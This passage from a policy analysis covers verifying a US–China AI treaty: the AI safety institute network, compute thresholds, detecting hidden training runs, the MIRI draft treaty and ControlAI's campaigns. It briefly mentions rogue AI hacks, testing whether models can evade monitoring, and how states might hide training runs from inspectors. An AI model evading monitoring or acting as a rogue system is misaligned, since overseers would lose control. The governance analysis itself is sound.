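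Military AI could be an earlier test of whether the United States and China will turn a shared promise into law. On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres again urged governments to begin negotiating a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). If Bessent's account is right, Trump and Xi have already accepted part of the principle. They could write their pledge into that agreement, or into a separate treaty if the United States refused to negotiate through the UN. They next plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

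## Could the network of AI safety institutes verify a treaty?

The international network of AI safety institutes could help a treaty with testing but could not check whether countries were complying. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its current name. The institutes mostly examine models that developers choose to show them, whereas verifying a treaty would require finding chips and training runs that somebody wanted to hide. Smaller training runs are harder to find, and in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it released that year had needed less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the main American state laws on frontier AI.

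### A network without China

The institute network grew out of the Seoul leaders' statement on AI safety science. It began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with the United States as its first chair. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) described the institutes as technical organisations that would advance AI safety, help governments understand the risks and suggest solutions, but it gave them no power to inspect anyone.

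China is absent partly because it had not signed the Seoul statement on which the founders built. But the founders invited Kenya, which had not signed either, so they could have invited China too. China might have declined. Dennis and colleagues observed in January 2025 that it does not regard Western-led forums such as the G7 as legitimate places to govern AI. A month later, Chinese institutions launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings existing research bodies together instead of creating a new government laboratory.

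### What the joint tests found

The network ran three joint testing exercises in its first year. For the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made up facts when answering from a document. The main lesson was that small differences in how each institute set up the tests changed the scores.

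Singapore led the second exercise in early 2025. Testers put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two downloadable models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. An AI judge and human reviewers both graded the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI judge's reliability also varied by language.

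In the third exercise, published in July 2025, the testers moved on to AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The testers mostly wanted to learn how to run such tests, so they did not try to rank the models.

Treaty negotiators would need this kind of work. If two governments tested the same model and one gave it more attempts at each task, they could disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold even if neither cheated. But the exercises were cooperative, and nobody was trying to conceal a model or contest a result. The network's reports on the second and third exercises also do not list the United States among the participants.

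The members have since tried to write down what they agree on. Britain's institute, UK AISI, set out the state of that work before the New Delhi summit in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members continued this work at a later meeting in Seoul with a document on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The governments and companies that signed the Paris declaration of 9 November 2026 thought the network could make test results easier to compare across regions, according to the text from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

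### Three new names in ten months

In 2025 the British institute, the American institute and the network all dropped "safety" from their names. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the network's name change.

| New name | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK, February 2025) | More emphasis on national security and crime, with a new team on criminal misuse; no work on bias or free speech | Tests of frontier models and research on loss of control; no announced cut in budget or staff |
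| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US, June 2025) | Became industry's main contact in government for AI testing; gained the tasks of assessing rivals' AI and resisting foreign regulation | Its home in the national standards agency and its voluntary agreements with developers; no new budget or staff figures |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) | Narrower focus on the science of measurement; Britain became coordinator | The same ten members; no announced budget or staff of its own |

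The British change was smaller than it looked. The minister responsible said at the time that the institute's work would not change, and it still studies loss of control, which it warned the prime minister about in November 2026. Its recruitment pages have since listed a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

The American change matters more for a treaty. The American institute started with at most $10 million from Congress for 2024, and its first director left four months before the renaming. The new centre still tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. But its instructions include protecting American companies from burdensome foreign rules, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation that found China's DeepSeek models less capable and less secure than American ones. That finding may well be right, but China would be very unlikely to accept the centre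 as a neutral inspector.

The British government now presents the network's work mainly as a way to build the public trust that AI adoption needs. But a treaty between rivals needs a way to check on a country that the other parties don't trust.

### What verification would need

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a team mostly from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two parts. In the first, a country declares how it uses its large clusters of AI chips, and inspectors check that each declared model came from the declared work and has the properties the treaty requires. In the second, inspectors establish that the country did not leave anything out, whether undeclared work in a known data centre or an entire secret data centre.

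The institutes' experience covers only one part of this, checking the properties of a declared model. For the rest, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers, drawing on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts:

- security features inside the chips that record what ran on them
- devices that intercept data moving between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
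- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- each country's own intelligence services.

In their view, any layer could verify compliance alone if countries built it fully. The last three need no new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A determined state could probably evade the first three until researchers solve a long list of engineering problems, such as designing sensors and enclosures that a host country cannot tamper with.

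Inspectors would also need a legal right to enter. Most of the institutes test models with the developer's permission, which it can withdraw. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which has powers over general-purpose models sold in Europe. Domestic law can also miss important events. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's law did not cover the OpenAI hack. A treaty would have to go much further than California's law and let foreign inspectors into data centres that hold commercial and perhaps military secrets.

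Both sides would then have to trust the equipment. American officials would not rely on a Chinese chip's record of its own activity, and Chinese officials would suspect an American sensor of spying. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a partial solution, which is to record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors could then check a country's account of what its chips did against the recording. This method would not reveal undeclared data centres.

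### A training run of 10^26 operations

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, about the peak rate of Nvidia's H100. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40% of that peak, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

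The run would take 29 days with 100,000 chips, more than nine months with 10,000, and nearly eight years with 1,000. According to the research group Epoch AI, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on a different Nvidia chip, the H800. That is about one twenty-fifth of the chip-hours the larger run would need.

The power needed is easier to see from outside than the computation. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives the power draw of 100,000 H100s as about 70 megawatts for the chips alone and about 150 with the rest of the servers and the network. The table scales that figure down for smaller runs of the same length.

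| Training run | Chip-hours | Chips needed for 29 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 100,000 | 150 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 10,000 | 15 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 690,000 | 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts |

Satellites can reliably detect power use down to about 10 megawatts. The largest run in the table uses far more than that, the middle one uses close to it, and the smallest uses much less.

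These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the chips reached only 30% of their peak, the largest run would take 93 million chip-hours. Many chips also work about twice as fast when they use less precise numbers, which would halve the time. An inspector who knew only how many chips a site had and how long they ran could easily misjudge the computation by a factor of two. Negotiators would have to define which operations count, and probably set the threshold with a margin for error.

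### What an inspector could find

Most of the evidence of the largest training run would exist before it started. Somebody would have bought 100,000 chips, connected a large power supply and built the cooling equipment, the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings in satellite images. Sellers, builders and electricity companies would have records.

The run itself would need many people. Teague and colleagues note that Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, the run in the example would stop about every half hour. Technicians would have to replace failed parts and clean or reconnect optical cables by hand, and any of them could talk to an inspector.

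A site of this size would be hard to hide, but its owner could say that the chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to train several smaller models, both of which would be lawful. To test that claim, inspectors would add up the work the owner had declared, compare it with what the chips could have done in that time, and ask about any gap. They could also repeat parts of the declared work to see whether the results matched.

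If a visit took six weeks to arrange, a 29-day training run could be over before inspectors arrived. The chips might by then be doing ordinary commercial work, and the inspectors would have to rely on electricity records, computer logs, saved copies of the model and the memories of staff. This is a strong reason to install permanent sensors instead of sending inspectors only after a suspicion arises.

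*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says a country could also make a large training run less conspicuous by splitting it among several smaller data centres, or by blurring the difference between training a model and using it. One possible defence is to limit how fast chips in different machines can exchange data, because large training runs need much faster connections than ordinary use does. The paper describes this as promising but lists many drawbacks, and the method depends on developers continuing to train models roughly as they do now.

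Watching the leading companies would not be enough either. According to Epoch AI, the five developers with the most resources together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how many chips remain unlocated. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a company. It had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total, although it was looking only for large sites. Around 3.4 million chips belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners, and the run in the example would need 3% of those.

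A treaty body would have legal powers that Epoch AI lacks, so it should do considerably better. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty begins. Any chips they miss could still be used to break the rules for years.

Teague and colleagues think a state would sooner hide its chips underground or inside an industrial building than in a data centre on the seabed. Inspectors could learn little from a seabed site's heat and noise. Power and cooling would be manageable there, but the constant repairs would be extremely difficult. Construction would also be conspicuous, because few shipyards can make the pressurised hulls and perhaps only 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables.

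### Why a single compute threshold may not work

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures on the company's progress. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language account, explains what they mean for regulation. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. Kaplan attributed this to better algorithms, which he thought had contributed more than computation to recent gains in capability. He said a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without a training run above 10^26 FLOP.

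California and New York use 10^26 operations to decide which models their frontier AI laws cover, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that 10^25 would be better. If a treaty used the lower threshold, inspectors would have to look for smaller runs than the example above, down to about 10,000 chips for a month, which is near the limit of what satellites reliably detect. A threshold low enough to cover dangerous models may be too low for inspectors to enforce. The problem would also grow each year as training a given model took fewer chips. At the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that took 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in about two years.

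People who follow AI closely disagreed about how bad this news was. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it really bad for most of the proposed agreements. The AI 2040 plan, for instance, assumes that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit better algorithms, so it would let developers publish them. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

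Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest. Anthropic's top models may have taken more than 10^26 operations, and a treaty should be concerned with how much computation the dangerous capabilities require. He had earlier estimated 3 × 10^26 for one family of Claude models, but now thinks they took about half the hardware he had assumed. His reply is fair, but even a well-informed outsider can misjudge a training run by a factor of two or more when the company publishes nothing, and inspectors would have similar difficulty with any site they could not enter.

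A treaty could instead limit all the computing power a project has, not just the amount used in its largest training run. Kaplan still called computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need enormous amounts of it for experiments, generating training data, and reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. A limit on total computing power would also be easier to inspect, because counting chips is easier than reconstructing how they were used.

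A limit on total computing power would slow but not end the search for better algorithms. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that about half would still have been possible if developers had been allowed only eight H100 chips. Some treaty advocates would restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such a rule, including methods for finding covert projects, but a small team with a new idea leaves far less evidence than a 150-megawatt data centre.

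The other possibility is to limit what models can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss is useful for research but flawed as a limit, because it leaves out what a model learns from reinforcement learning. By 凤凰网's figures, a limit on loss could have blocked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but allowed the company's more capable o3. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers do not pay for low loss.

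Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, including whether it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's trouble in judging its own models' capabilities used to be a good reason to use computation to trigger a rule instead, but its disclosure now makes computation look unreliable too. Negotiators would probably need to use both a limit on chips to decide whom to inspect and tests to decide what a developer may do next.

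### What the institutes could and could not do

The institutes know best how to test finished models, so they would have more to do under a treaty that used such tests than under one based on computation alone. They could agree on how to run each test, how many attempts a model gets and how to report the result. They could also write the rules for counting training operations.

The institutes' technical staff might be even more valuable than their methods, because few other people in government know how to examine a frontier model. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators test models before release, with access similar to an employee's. Institute staff could take some of those posts, and a treaty could make the companies' promise binding. Baker and colleagues also suggest that the institutes fund research on verification and take part in trials of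 it. In such a trial, an institute might attach sensors to a data centre in its own country and invite engineers to try to fool them.

Inspecting sites, unlike testing models, requires a legal right to enter, permanent equipment on site, and staff whom both the United States and China accept. The network has none of these, and adding China as a member would only partly meet the staffing requirement. An institute can test a model only after somebody has found it, and finding hidden sites is mostly the work of intelligence agencies, customs officers and whoever tracks chips from the factory.

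The American and Chinese bodies could still start small by running the same tests on a model that anyone can download, as the network did with Llama in 2024, and comparing the scores. Neither government would have to reveal a secret, and their staff would learn whether they could agree on a measurement before a treaty depended on it.

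## What have treaty advocates drafted and campaigned for since 2025?

Treaty advocates have asked governments for far more than joint tests. Since 2025 they have drafted a full agreement between the United States and China, gathered more than 70,000 signatures for a ban on superintelligence, and persuaded legislators in London and Washington to propose national bans. No government has adopted any of these proposals. Some governments have taken up the advocates' concerns, but mostly after the Hugging Face breach in the summer of 2026, so it is hard to tell how much the campaigns contributed.

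### What advocates wanted from the summits

Some advocates expected the summits themselves to produce a treaty. PauseAI, a protest movement, argued in *Why we need AI Safety Summits* that a pause has to be international because countries are locked in a race, just as companies are. It said this would require a treaty, which governments would have to negotiate in person. PauseAI's main goal was to persuade one government to host the negotiations. Britain announced the Bletchley summit five weeks after the movement's first protest, though officials may well have been planning it already.

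PauseAI got less than it wanted from each summit. It noted that Bletchley led to no binding treaty, although the countries there acknowledged problems of control. In May 2024 it held a protest to press ministers to attend the Seoul summit and open treaty talks there. Before the Paris summit, it thought the kind of international regulation it wanted was increasingly unlikely. PauseAI wanted governments to negotiate law at the summits, which none of the hosts had ever offered to do.

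### The MIRI agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most complete draft treaty so far. It has fifteen articles, one of which includes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

The United States and China would be the founding members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. A technical body would track chips, approve training methods and adjust the thresholds, but either founding member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could immediately change a threshold for up to thirty days. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, might accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

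Under the agreement, anyone training a new model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Further training of a model that existed before the agreement would be illegal above 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues added this lower limit because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't recall those models, but they could stop people from greatly improving them. The technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

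Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 operations at full speed, and about five years at 40% of peak speed. A developer who stayed below the chip limit would therefore need years to exceed the training limit.

The agreement would also restrict research into cheaper or more powerful general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways to train a model across scattered computers. Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their proposal but think it necessary. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress in a single step. Another discovery like that could undermine the thresholds with little warning. They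 think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblower programmes.

A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The other parties could then impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. They could do the same to a country that never joined. A country could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would have to surrender or destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and so would lose most of its AI industry.

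As written, the draft passes all four tests. Its weakest point is that the council acts by consensus. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site needs the council's approval, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model Scher and colleagues used for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. The draft partly compensates for the consensus rule with permanent monitoring of declared sites and with each country's own intelligence services, and blocking an inspection would also warn other countries.

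*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The drafters present the treaty as an example for negotiators to rework, and admit that they are not policymakers and not well versed in international law.

They also don't expect governments to adopt it in one step. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China begin by promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then open secure channels between officials, exchange information about their most important systems and notify each other of major training runs. They negotiate verified limits and invite other countries to join only after taking these steps. By December 2026 the two countries had agreed on a channel for AI incidents, a small part of this path. They had not agreed to announce training runs, the first step from which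 either side would learn much about the other's frontier models.

### How ControlAI's plans differ

ControlAI, a British campaign group, wants individual countries to act first. In the first phase of its plan, *A Narrow Path*, countries pass laws and build institutions that should prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The next phase adds international institutions to keep geopolitical rivalry or a rogue project from undoing those measures. The proposal by Scher and colleagues has no end date and requires the two strongest AI powers to take part from the start. Any country could begin ControlAI's plan immediately, but it would have no assurance that others would follow.

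ControlAI has since written a law with which Britain could begin. The table compares ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* with the MIRI draft.

| Point | MIRI draft | ControlAI's UK bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The United States, China and countries that join | People and companies in the UK, and the British state |
| Main ban | Training above 10^24 FLOP | Developing AI that could overpower or evade the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |
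| Chips | Clusters above 16 H100s go into monitored sites | Designated suppliers of computing power record who uses it and why |
| Research | Limits on work that makes general-purpose AI stronger or cheaper to train | No work on AI that carries out AI research largely by itself |
| Penalties | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force | Up to life in prison, or for companies a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
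| Way out | Twelve months' notice and loss of large chip clusters | Repeal by Parliament |

The bill contains no compute threshold, so better algorithms would not make it obsolete. But a court would have to judge what an AI system could do, which Anthropic has found difficult even with its own models. The bill also covers much more than superintelligence. Under its terms, a meaningful improvement in a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop weapons without human direction would be evidence of a substantial risk. Many new frontier models would probably show at least one such improvement, so their developers could face prosecution unless they had taken the required precautions.

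Other drafts would require less. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti co-wrote, would ban AI systems above an agreed amount of computation but leave the enforcement agency to later negotiations. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would require oversight of systems above a compute threshold instead of banning them. This proposal is much closer to what governments discussed in autumn 2026, though it would help less if, as MIRI believes, nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe.

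### Objections to the drafts

Political will is the most obvious thing missing, and Scher and colleagues concede that it does not yet exist. MIRI replies that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or a near miss could change governments' minds quickly. The Hugging Face breach was a modest test of this claim. It led governments to call within weeks for testing, reporting and an international institution, but not for a ban.

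Even a willing government might doubt that the others could enforce the agreement. Countries would keep their chips, so one that decided to cheat openly could soon start a large training run. If countries instead destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues let countries keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on inspections and the threat of force to prevent open cheating. They also suggest stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences.

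Some treaty advocates admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The threat of force is also least credible between the United States and China, where it would matter most, because both have nuclear weapons and neither is likely to bomb a data centre in the other. A mutual off switch would deter them better, if their engineers could build one that both sides trusted.

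Others think a halt is premature. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict how much training will produce a dangerous capability, so governments should stop well short of it. If governments wait until a dangerous model exists, or until AI can automate much of AI research, they will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which takes more intrusive inspections. The draft concentrates on training, but companies already use AI to build their next models, as Britain's AI Security Institute has warned, so the simplest version of the agreement may already be out of date.

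Another worry is that the agreement would concentrate power. Governments would track chips, watch researchers and approve training runs, and an authoritarian government could abuse all of these powers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison assumes somebody could control it, which they doubt. More practically, they point out that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict sensitive research, and argue that narrow powers and public reporting would limit abuse.

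The draft also concentrates power in a few countries, and the reply to this concern is less satisfying. Any amendment that the United States and China agree on would take effect for every party, including those that rejected it, contrary to the default rule for treaties. Scher and colleagues defend the small council as faster and more realistic, and expect that countries with particular leverage over AI might join it. The Netherlands, home of ASML, would have good reason to insist on a seat before signing.

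Countries outside the agreement might also use the pause to get ahead. The draft would deny them AI chips and chip-making equipment, offer members access to AI infrastructure, and allow action against anyone who tried to build superintelligence anyway. This plan is fairly convincing because the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so outsiders would start far behind and would struggle to buy the hardware they needed. But they could catch up if training came to need much less computing power, which is why the draft also restricts research.

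Scher and colleagues also concede that the United States would give up its technological lead under the agreement. They think the agreement is worth that loss, but President Trump has cited that lead as his reason for avoiding guardrails. Better drafting would not overcome his objection unless he came to believe that the race itself was dangerous.

### Two public appeals

The drafts are meant for negotiators, while two short appeals in autumn 2025 were meant to show that many prominent people wanted some kind of limit on AI. Both appeals left the details to governments.

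Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", AI uses or behaviours that would be banned everywhere, and to enforce them strongly. Their examples include AI control of nuclear launches, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the campaign does not endorse a specific list, so its signatories may not agree on which uses or behaviours to ban.

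More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Unusually, the signatories come from both sides of the AI race between the United States and China. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, Z.ai, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who also signed, now lead a UN panel that is not allowed to recommend policy. A government that dislikes the panel's findings could cite their signatures to question its neutrality.

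In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the campaign's deadline, governments were still far from the agreement it wanted. The closest match was the understanding between the United States and China on human control of military decisions, but it has no enforcement, and the part about nuclear weapons predates the campaign.

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI* reported more than 700 signatories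 at launch.

The number of signatures passed 50,000 soon afterwards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, and later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a separate petition. The signatures show that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines, but they are weak evidence of support for a treaty, because the statement does not mention one and a general ban is much easier to endorse than foreign inspectors or limits on research.

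### The turn to national parliaments

ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians in late 2024 with about three staff and no political connections. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 supporters, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Nearly half of the politicians it met who had not already supported the campaign signed after the meeting. The assessment compares ControlAI favourably with eight other British campaigns, but its two authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they disclose. They also found that ministers had at least 530 meetings with the AI industry or its allies over a similar period, and about one with ControlAI.

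The 125 supporters signed a statement that superintelligence would compromise national and global security and that Britain should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems, but they did not endorse a ban. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign, said that success would also mean serious investment in Britain's own AI. Such investment is compatible with a ban on superintelligence but could conflict with a strict cap on training.

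In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and colleagues from three parties proposed an amendment that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September he introduced ControlAI's bill in the House of Commons, which would require the government to seek a global ban. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic law as "a first step toward an international agreement". Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this kind rarely become law because they lack government support and parliamentary time. MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue.

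In Canada, ControlAI asks for a treaty more directly. The politicians who signed its Canadian statement want their government to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*.

The Future of Life Institute made its own demands on 24 September 2026, after the UN meetings. Besides excluding unsafe companies from markets, Aguirre wanted every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, to make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to halt the most dangerous capabilities. He singled out recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI. These measures would limit developers and penalize violations, but countries would still need a treaty to verify that others were enforcing the same rules.

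A halt to recursive self-improvement would also be hard to write into law. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), critics of a proposed American framework object that neither recursive self-improvement nor loss of control has an agreed test. They note that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had not settled which incidents count. ControlAI's bill defines automated AI research as work in which AI largely chooses the aims or methods without a person's approval at each important stage. That is more precise, but a company could perhaps comply by having an engineer approve each stage without reviewing it carefully.

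American campaigners have worked mainly through Congress. On 23 July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, prepared to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. ControlAI backed it, and the Future of Life Institute praised it. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. According to MeriTalk, companies that broke the ban would face dissolution, individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and the government would have to pursue international agreements. Semafor reported that advocacy groups were also commenting on a bipartisan draft Senate bill. Senator Ted Cruz described his work with colleagues as aimed at catastrophic biological and nuclear threats, a much narrower goal.

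Two days after the midterm elections in November, the Future of Life Institute announced that "the pro-human movement is winning". Transformer's analysis of the results gives the claim some support, since campaign groups that favour AI safety did well and industry-funded ones did poorly. But AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local contests.

### Did the campaigns move a government?

Campaigners may have had the most effect in Britain. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave his AI minister a place at cabinet meetings, which Berger called significant. In July, Sobel wrote that AI safety had to form part of Britain's G20 presidency, and in September Burnham announced that he would use the presidency to seek a global AI agreement. This is the closest match between a campaigner's request and a later government decision.

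The timing does not prove that one caused the other. Burnham took office in the same month that OpenAI disclosed the breach, and ministers have cited incidents and warnings from AI companies as reasons for their plans. ControlAI briefed the prime minister's office before May 2026, under a different prime minister. Its list of supporters also seems to have grown little between May and the end of July, so a jump in numbers probably did not lead the politicians it had already persuaded to press harder.

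The campaign has so far failed to secure domestic legislation. In December 2025 an MP called it "profoundly disappointing" that the government planned no AI bill in that session, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025). A year later the government still preferred to wait for an international agreement, whereas ControlAI wants domestic law first. According to Forkast, Britain and every other G20 member endorsed the group's Carolina Principles in early September 2026. Those principles advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI. Sobel introduced his bill a week after the endorsement.

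The American evidence is similar. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) links Lieu's bill to the breach OpenAI had disclosed days earlier. Lieu had also signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI began its campaign, so he needed little persuading. Sanders's office cited recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the reason for its bill. Axios reports that Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the group behind the *AI 2040* plan, but American policy moved in the opposite direction.

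The campaigns have therefore influenced legislators more clearly than governments. They may still have helped by preparing proposals in advance. MIRI published its treaty eight months before the breach became public, and Sobel's amendment on emergency shutdowns came four months before. The breach led governments to discuss control, but none took up a prohibition that campaigners had already written. A worse incident would be more likely to bring such texts into use.

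### Did advocates give up on diplomacy?

Advocates turned to parliaments while continuing to pursue international diplomacy. The red lines campaign launched at the General Assembly, and its organisers say their lines should build on voluntary commitments companies have already made. Communications of the ACM reported that Bengio and Aguirre gave the main speeches at a meeting on AI safety held during the Assembly. PauseAI also signed the campaign's call, although it had become less hopeful about the summits.

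Advocates were just as active a year later. In September 2026, Bengio asked the Security Council for licensing, and the Future of Life Institute answered the Call for Control within a week by demanding immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. The institute also sponsored a forum in New York with six governments and other organisations, where ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin in November. CeSIA, the French group whose director is a lead organiser of the red lines campaign, criticised the Paris Call for lacking any means of enforcement. Advocates were pressing these meetings for stronger promises, which suggests they had not given up on them.

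Treaty advocates have largely abandoned the idea that an AI summit would write the treaty. MIRI would begin with talks between Washington and Beijing, ControlAI would begin with national bans, and Sobel wants Britain to use the G20. Rufo Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, thinks even an agreement among a hundred countries would fail without the United States and China, and would focus on persuading Trump to lead a treaty with Xi. These approaches need different allies, and success with one could complicate another. China might see a ban negotiated by Britain and its partners as yet another agreement among a small group of countries, and a deal between Trump and Xi could leave British campaigners with no say in its terms.

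## How have binding limits on dangerous technologies come about before?

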